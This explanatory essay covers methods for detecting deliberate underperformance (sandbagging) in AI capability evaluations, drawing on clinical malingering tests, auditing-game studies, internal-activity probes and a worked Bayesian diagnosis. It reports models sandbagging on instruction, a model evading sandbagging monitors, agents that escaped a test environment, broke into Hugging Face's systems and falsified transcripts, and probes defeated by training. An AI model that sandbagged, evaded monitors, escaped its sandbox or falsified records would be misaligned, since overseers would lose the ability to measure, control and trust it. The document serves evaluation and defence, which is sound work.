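Different tests for faking catch different people. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, one test caught 16 of 20 people told to fake memory problems, another caught 14, and together they caught 18. None of the 20 honest participants failed either test, though with so few people the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 14%. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009), a study of 1,032 people with conditions such as alleged brain injury or chronic pain, also found that scores below chance turn up more often when examiners use several tests.

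More tests also give an honest person more chances to fail. If honest people have a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, 41% of them will fail at least one, but only 8% will fail two or more. Clinicians therefore usually require two failures before they doubt someone's effort, unless one score is clearly below chance.

Sweet and colleagues add that people may fake poor memory but not poor attention, so clinicians should check each area of ability. An AI system could likewise deliberately underperform in only one area, so a pass in arithmetic would be weak evidence of its effort in chemistry.

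### Telling language models to underperform

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the clinical method works on language models. The study ran three small models on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four sets of instructions, for a total of 24,000 trials. Before collecting data, Cacioli predicted that telling the models to underperform would push at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject significantly below the 10% accuracy expected from guessing.

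None of the 12 fell below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over the four subjects, including when it was told to pick the answer least likely to be right.

| Model | Answering normally | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 43% | 6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 39% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 26% | 21% |

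Qwen and Phi mostly didn't follow the instruction to underperform, so their results in that condition don't test the method. When the instruction was specific, they could avoid right answers, and both scored well below chance overall. But in law, Qwen got 12.0% right and Phi 8.4%, on about 167 questions each, which is too close to the 10% expected by chance to show avoidance.

Llama followed the instruction to underperform by favouring the middle of the answer list, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Picking answers by letter doesn't push a score below chance, because the favoured letter is sometimes right. On physics questions where E was correct, Llama's accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points when it was told to do badly.

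Deliberate wrong answers are also harder to detect when questions have ten options instead of two. Suppose a system knows 30% of the answers, deliberately gets all of those questions wrong and guesses on the rest. On 100 two-option questions, it would get about 35 right instead of the 50 expected from guessing. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would catch it about 70% of the time. On 100 ten-option questions, it would get about 7 right instead of 10, and the same kind of test would catch it only about 7% of the time.

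Cacioli's larger sample could reliably detect scores of 6% or lower. To score that low by avoiding what it knew and guessing the rest, a model would have to know at least 40% of the answers. Llama's normal scores suggest that it knew less than 20% in physics and law, so the test might have missed avoidance there. The test was better able to detect avoidance in economics and psychology, where Llama knew roughly 44% and 53% of the answers, but Llama still scored 30.0% and 41.8%.

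This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a model can recognise a bad option without knowing the right one. When Qwen picked the least likely answer on physics questions, it got 3.0% right, while the calculation predicts about 7%.

### What answer positions reveal

Llama might have favoured the middle letters because of how the benchmark arranges its options. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated each question's options by a random number of places, which moved the right answer to a new letter. The study used the same three models and 2,000 questions, but only Llama's behaviour changed enough to analyse.

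Cacioli's main test, specified in advance, gave an ambiguous result. If Llama chose purely by letter, it should have picked the same letter before and after the rotation. It did so on 37.3% of questions, short of the 50% Cacioli required. On another 19.7%, it picked the same answer under its new letter.

The overall pattern of letters hardly changed. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With the rotated options, it got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. It scored 38.0% overall when it answered normally.

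The 4.3% is below chance, but letter preference alone could explain it. If few of a benchmark's correct answers are at the letters a model chooses most often, the model could look as if it were avoiding answers it knew were correct. An evaluator should spread the correct answers evenly over the positions before interpreting any score below chance.

Cacioli measures how evenly a model uses the letters with normalised entropy:

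evenness = −[p₁ ln(p₁) + p₂ ln(p₂) + … + p₁₀ ln(p₁₀)] / ln(10)

Here p₁ is the share of answers at option A, p₂ the share at B, and so on. The result is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's evenness fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was told to underperform. An evaluator can calculate evenness from the answers alone, but Cacioli doesn't know how often it would raise a false alarm, and only one model showed the pattern.

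A third study suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) found that two Llama models chose the same letter every time when they received only the answer format and no question. A model that doesn't know the answers may also favour one letter, so this pattern can't show that it is hiding knowledge.

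Answers that cluster at one position can still contain information about ability. When told to underperform, the two models gave 49.6% and 64.3% of their answers at a single position, but they still did better on questions they had answered correctly under normal instructions. The correlations between ease and success were about 0.37 and 0.36. Under a more complicated instruction, one model chose the same letter 99.9% of the time and the other 87.4%, and the correlation effectively disappeared. An evaluator who sees this clustering should therefore check whether success still depends on difficulty. If there is no trustworthy normal run to compare with, the evaluator could use difficulty ratings from other systems.

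All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and followed explicit instructions. A stronger model might choose which answers to avoid based on their content, and below-chance scores could then be more useful than they were here.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether auditors could identify underperforming models. The auditors received five models, two of which scored below their real ability on some tests. The other three did not, but some had odd habits, such as switching languages. The auditors could compare each model with a weaker one that they knew to be honest.

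In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read the models' work, try different prompts and examine internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was underperforming:

| Model | Actually underperforming? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
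| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. The confidence figures may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to count a model as caught.

The auditors' false alarms show that an unexpected weakness can be mistaken for deliberate underperformance. Yew was the weak comparison model, renamed and altered to look larger. The auditors expected more from a larger model, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious. An automated tool flagged Baobab for aiming for a score of "almost exactly 50%" because it had scored 49.9%. Trying different prompts didn't help, since this often raised honest models' scores as much as those of the deliberately underperforming ones.

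Asking a model whether it underperforms on purpose is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked two ordinary Llama models, which nobody had trained to underperform, 11 questions about deliberate underperformance. The larger model falsely confessed on 3 questions and the smaller one on 6.

### Training on one correct example

The most effective method in the auditing game was to train a model on a single correct demonstration. The auditors chose a task the model had struggled with, trained it repeatedly on a stronger model's successful solution, and then tested it on all the tasks. The training raised Cedar's performance to or above its real level, which led the auditors to identify it as deliberately underperforming. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking tasks where Oak was underperforming, but a later analysis showed that it would have worked there too.

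One example is too little to teach most skills from scratch, so a large rise in score suggests that the model already had the ability. But the example can also show an honest model what kind of answer scores well. After this training, Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the honest comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most of the models scored almost perfectly at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

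The size of the rise is also a poor measure of how much a model held back. Oak's score on the hacking tasks rose by about 35 points, but its hidden ability accounted for only 13 of them. Taylor and colleagues also used the stage of training with the highest test score, which would make some gains look larger by chance. Testing the chosen version on new questions would correct for this.

The AI Security Institute's study summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, distinguishes removing underperformance from detecting it. For a capability profile, removing it is often enough. If a system's chart-reading score rises from 40% to 75% after one demonstration, and the rise holds on new charts, the evaluator can record 75% as what the system can do under those conditions without knowing whether it had been holding back.

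The method requires access to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack, and a correct solution to demonstrate, which may not exist for open-ended work. The demonstration also has to come from the right kind of task, because training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. Both underperforming models came from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a system with its own reasons to hold back might respond less to training.

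### Looking for knowledge inside the model

An evaluator with access to a model's internal activity can also look for knowledge that the model's answers don't show. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one.

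Dingeto took questions that a model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything, and averaged the difference in its internal activity between the right and wrong options. The result was a pattern associated with recognising the right answer. On a new question, the option whose activity best matched this pattern was the one the model seemed to recognise as right.

When eight open models were told to give answers that contradicted what they knew, the method found the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. When the models didn't know the answer, it found the right one 28% to 40% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. After researchers trained a model to remove certain knowledge, the method's accuracy on that material fell to about the same level as on questions the models couldn't answer. The method could therefore distinguish hidden knowledge from knowledge that was missing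 or no longer accessible.

Real audits are harder because the evaluator may not know which questions the model can answer. To flag hidden answers then, Dingeto's method needs an earlier version of the same model for comparison. On three models, its AUROC for telling hidden answers from unknown ones ranged from 0.72 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Its results are useful evidence about a group of questions, but too unreliable to determine whether the model is hiding its answer to any particular one. Dingeto also limits the claim to models that nobody has trained to defeat the test. Recognising a right answer among several doesn't show that a model could produce it, or carry out a long task that depends on it.

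### What to enter in the profile

These results support different entries for an area where a system scored badly:

| Finding | Entry in the profile |
|---|---|
| Reliably below chance, on fair questions with balanced answer positions | Some knowledge present, level unknown |
| Near chance | No ability shown, but holding back remains possible |
| Answers pile up at one position and success doesn't depend on difficulty | Invalid result, to retest in another format |
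| Score rises after one demonstration and stays up on new questions | The higher score, marked "after training" |
| Score stays low after training that worked on a comparable system | Weakness more likely |
| Internal activity points to right answers the system didn't give | Knowledge probably present, ability to use it untested |

Some results won't clearly fit any of these rows. *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity* (Erdodi, 2022) combined several validity measures for 452 patients and found that "indeterminate" was a legitimate third outcome between pass and fail. Someone evaluating an AI system can use the same label instead of recording a doubtful score as a strength or a weakness.

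A system's good scores still count after it fails a validity test. The Institute of Medicine advises clinicians to accept a normal score as evidence of at least normal ability even when the patient has failed such a test, because poor effort can lower a score but can't easily raise it. The same applies to an AI system if the evaluator has ruled out memorised answers and cheating. If a system scores 85% in arithmetic but fails a validity test in chemistry, the evaluator can record the arithmetic score as a minimum, but leaves the low chemistry scores out of the profile until there is a valid result.

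## Combining the tests to diagnose one weakness

Most tests rule out only some of the possible causes of a low score, so an evaluator usually needs several tests. Combining them works best if the evaluator first predicts what result each cause would produce. The invented case below starts with a puzzling low score and ends with an entry in the profile.

An evaluator gives a system 200 spatial planning tasks. Each shows the floor plan of an office building as a grid of text characters and asks for a route a robot could take to carry furniture through it. The system attempts 40 tasks and gets 10 right. On the other 160, it gives general advice about moving furniture or replies that it can't plan a route through this building. In most other areas, it attempts nearly every task and gets about 85% right. Its success rate on all 200 planning tasks could be anywhere from 5% to 85%, depending on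 how many of the skipped tasks it could have solved.

### What each explanation predicts

The evaluator considers four explanations. The system may be unable to plan routes. It may be able to plan but unable to read the grid, as in Burden's example of a dog that would fail a written intelligence test partly because it can't read. Its training may have taught it to decline questions about the layout of real buildings, because the answers could help a burglar. Or it may be underperforming on purpose. A trained refusal explains the skipped tasks more easily than the wrong answers, but it could explain both if it also leads the system to give vague, incomplete plans.

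Four tests are available. The evaluator can force the system to attempt a random sample of the tasks it skipped, describe the same floor plans as lists of rooms and doors, present the same grids as garden mazes, or train a copy of the system on one correct solution. The table shows the most likely result under each explanation:

| Explanation | Forced trial | Reworded task (list of rooms) | Harmless paired task (garden maze) | One-demonstration training |
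|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability absent | Low score | Low score | Low score | Little change |
| Poor prompt or format | Low score | Sharp rise | Low score, because the grid is the same | Probably a rise, because the solution shows how to read the grid |
| Trained refusal | Still declines, or does well once it complies | A rise only if the wording triggered the refusal | High score | Possibly a rise, because the solution shows the system complying |
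| Deliberate underperformance | Low score | Low score | Low score, if it is hiding the skill itself | Sharp rise |

An absent ability and deliberate underperformance should produce the same results on the first three tests, so only training is likely to distinguish them. The other two explanations are easier to isolate, one by changing the format and the other with the mazes.

Even apparently irrelevant prompts raised some honest models' scores in the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran. As a control, the evaluator should therefore make a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the rooms, and check that the list of rooms raises the score by much more.

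The evaluator starts with the forced trial, using 50 of the 160 skipped tasks. The system gets 10 right, gets 28 wrong and still declines 12. Its success rate on the skipped tasks is therefore between 20% and 44%, which puts its overall rate between 21% and 40%. The low score best fits an absent ability, but the 12 refusals mean a trained refusal is still possible, and the trial can't rule out the other two explanations.

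### A worked Bayesian update

The evaluator then gives each explanation a prior probability. Weak spatial skills are common in current models, so the explanation that the system lacks the ability gets 0.5. Deliberate underperformance gets 0.1, which is high given how little evidence there is that systems do it without being told to.

Next, the evaluator trains a copy of the system on one correct solution. Before looking at the result, the evaluator estimates how likely each explanation makes a sharp rise, meaning at least 20 percentage points on new floor plans. The score does rise sharply. To update, the evaluator multiplies each prior by the chance of that result and divides by the total:

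| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a sharp rise | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability absent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Poor prompt or format | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 33% |
| Trained refusal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 28% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 25% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.36 | 100% |

The rise in score is strong evidence that the system has the ability, and it lowers the probability that the ability is absent from 50% to 14%. A rise is most likely if the system was underperforming deliberately, but there is still a 75% chance that something else caused the low score.

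If the score had hardly moved, the probability that the system lacked the ability would have risen to 70%, and the probability that it was deliberately underperforming would have dropped below 2%.

These figures depend on probabilities that nobody can measure precisely. Training on one solution might teach the system more than the evaluator expects, as it did in Taylor and colleagues' games of noughts and crosses. If the chance of a sharp rise in a system without the ability is 0.3 instead of 0.1, an absent ability is still the most probable explanation, at 33%. If the prior for deliberate underperformance is 1% and the other 9 points go to an absent ability, the training result raises the probability of deliberate underperformance to only 3%. The evaluator should publish the priors and show how the conclusion changes with them.

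The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the four explanations is true. A system could both lack the ability and have a trained refusal, or the cause could be something not on the list, such as a reasoning budget that is too small. If several results in a row are improbable under every explanation, the list is probably incomplete.

### Choosing the next test

A good next test is one on which the remaining explanations predict different results. Testing every combination of conditions isn't practical. Burden points out that the number of samples needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Four formats, five wordings and three levels of help already make 60 combinations, or 3,000 runs at 50 tasks each.

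The evaluator compares three options by estimating the chance of a high score (or, for training, a sharp rise) under each explanation. After any result, the evaluator would pick whichever explanation was then most probable. The last column shows how often that pick would be right:

| Next test | Absent | Format | Refusal | Deliberate | Chance of picking the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
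| Train on another solution | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| List of rooms | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 49% |
| Garden mazes | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 54% |

Without another test, choosing the most likely cause would be right 33% of the time. With a second round of training, the estimate rises to only 36%, and that is too optimistic because the second round would probably give the same result as the first, whatever the cause.

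The mazes look like the best test, so the evaluator runs them on the original system, which scores badly. The probability of a trained refusal falls to 6%, and the probability of a format problem rises to 45%. The evaluator then gives the system the list of rooms, and it gets 36 of 50 routes right. A format problem is now 86% probable, deliberate underperformance 7%, a trained refusal 4% and an absent ability 2%. The system can plan routes fairly well, but not from a grid of characters.

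The same calculation shows that the evaluator used the tests in a poor order. With the original priors, either the mazes or the list of rooms would have led to the right pick about 64% of the time, compared with 57% for training. They also use fewer resources, so it usually makes sense to try them first.

How much testing is needed also depends on what the evaluator has to decide. Someone worried about a dangerous skill may only need to know whether the system has it. That evaluator could have stopped after the training result, which had already made this 86% probable. Someone who wants to use the system to plan routes needs to know that the grid was the problem.

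The remaining 7% assigned to deliberate underperformance is hard to eliminate by watching the system work. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's finding that its Astra model can underperform when told to, including in ways that escape monitors built to catch this. A monitor's failure to find underperformance is therefore weak evidence of honest effort.

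### When a good score is in doubt

The same approach works for a suspiciously good score. Suppose the system also solves 90 of 100 puzzles about packing boxes into a van, and it has a tool for running code. The evaluator can remove the tool, invent new puzzles or cap the system's reasoning:

| How it may succeed | Without the code tool | New puzzles | Capped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans efficiently without help | Little change | Little change | Little change |
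| Writes a program that tries every arrangement | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| Remembers published solutions | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| Checks arrangements one by one in its reasoning | Little change | Little change | Large fall |

Here the system scores 40% without the tool and 88% on new puzzles with it, while its scores on a comparison task hardly change. It is probably writing a program, which is a good way to pack a van as long as the tool is available.

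### Reporting the result

A profile should show how uncertain each entry is and explain every blank. The evaluator's report on this system might include these rows:

| Task and conditions | Success rate | 95% range | Basis, or reason for the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes from a list of rooms | 72% | 58% to 83% | 50 forced trials |
| Routes from a character grid | 21% to 40% | 14% to 51% | 40 tasks it chose and 50 forced trials, 12 of which it declined |
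| Van packing with code | 90% | 83% to 94% | 100 tasks |
| Van packing without code | 40% | 31% to 50% | The same 100 tasks |
| Routes from photographs | Blank | | The system declined every forced trial |
| Routes around moving people | Blank | | The evaluator didn't test this |
| Routes planned by an unreleased version | Blank | | The developer refused access |

In the second row, the first range accounts for the 12 tasks the system still declined, and the wider one also includes sampling error. The diagnosis and its priors belong in a separate note, because the measured success rates would still be valid even if the diagnosis were wrong.

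Each reason for a blank calls for a different response. More forced trials would fill the row on moving people, but they won't help with the photographs. The last row needs the most caution because a developer might refuse access when it expects a bad result. The result would then be missing not at random, this time because of the developer's choices.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an evaluator can report such gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are even though they can't check the hidden evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators always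 state whether redactions matter to their conclusions.

### Tests that share a flaw

Two tests that can go wrong for the same reason don't provide two independent pieces of evidence. A warning sign that is nine times as likely in a system that is holding back as in an honest one raises a 10% starting probability of holding back to 50%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 90%. If the same harmless quirk would produce both signs, the second adds nothing and the probability should stay at 50%.

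Taylor and colleagues trained an honest model to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. Such habits made honest models look suspicious to auditors reading their work, and the double negatives also triggered probes meant to detect deception from the models' internal activity. If auditors and probes both flag a model, the cause could therefore be a trained habit instead of deception.

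In the invented case, the forced trials and the mazes both used character grids. The calculation allows for this because a format problem was on the list of explanations, but it can't allow for a flaw that nobody listed. If a bug in the marking program rejected correct routes, every test would produce a low score and seem to confirm that the ability was absent. Checking some answers by hand would be more useful than adding another test marked by the same program.

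Even the record of a test can be unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Some of the agents learned to falsify the commands and outputs in their transcripts. Charnock and colleagues report that this affected about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators reviewed. If several tests rely on the same transcripts, falsified entries can make all of them unreliable.

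### Tests that systems have trained on

Training a model on a published test can change what the test measures. If the garden mazes became a standard test, a developer might train its next model on them. That model could do well on the mazes and still be unable to plan routes through buildings. These results would match the table's predictions for a trained refusal, even though the model had only practised the mazes.

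An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping some tasks private and generating new layouts for each evaluation. Tests of internal activity need similar protection. Taylor and colleagues didn't let the team that built the models train them against the auditors' probes, because earlier research had shown that such training can defeat probes. Their results therefore apply to probes that developers have kept out of training, and an evaluator who can't confirm this should trust a probe less.

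### Access to the model

Three of the four tests need only black-box access, which means sending a system questions and reading its answers. The fourth, training, needs more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes training as grey-box access, along with a limited view of the model's internal activity, and considers training a more reliable way to find the upper limit of a capability. White-box access includes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To use the training test, an evaluator needs either the weights or a developer willing to run the training.

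An evaluator with only black-box access can't run one-demonstration training, and that can matter a great deal. Suppose such an evaluator starts from the same priors and sees low scores on both the mazes and the list of rooms. The probability that the ability is absent rises to 78%, but the probability of deliberate underperformance also rises, from 10% to 12%. One-demonstration training would then raise that 12% to 46% if the score jumped, or lower it to 2% if it didn't.

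*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says outside evaluators' access is often limited to black-box testing and dependent on the developer's discretion. Since September 2026, some developers have begun to offer more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six members and uses company equipment, and that Anthropic can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

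In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what they may see, which includes saved versions of models, training data and evaluation data. He welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access isn't employee-like. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and can't publish results about internal-only ones, but they will report what further access they requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

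These programmes focus mainly on whether models behave safely, so they won't automatically produce better capability profiles, but the same access could shorten a diagnosis. Training records or conversations with the engineers might show whether a model had learned to decline questions about buildings, without any maze tests. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes a researcher complaining that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

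Evaluators may still find it hard to publish what they learn this way. Apollo Research can't report information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings and access. For a capability profile, that disclosure should state whether the evaluator could train the model, since access to a saved version doesn't necessarily include permission to change it.
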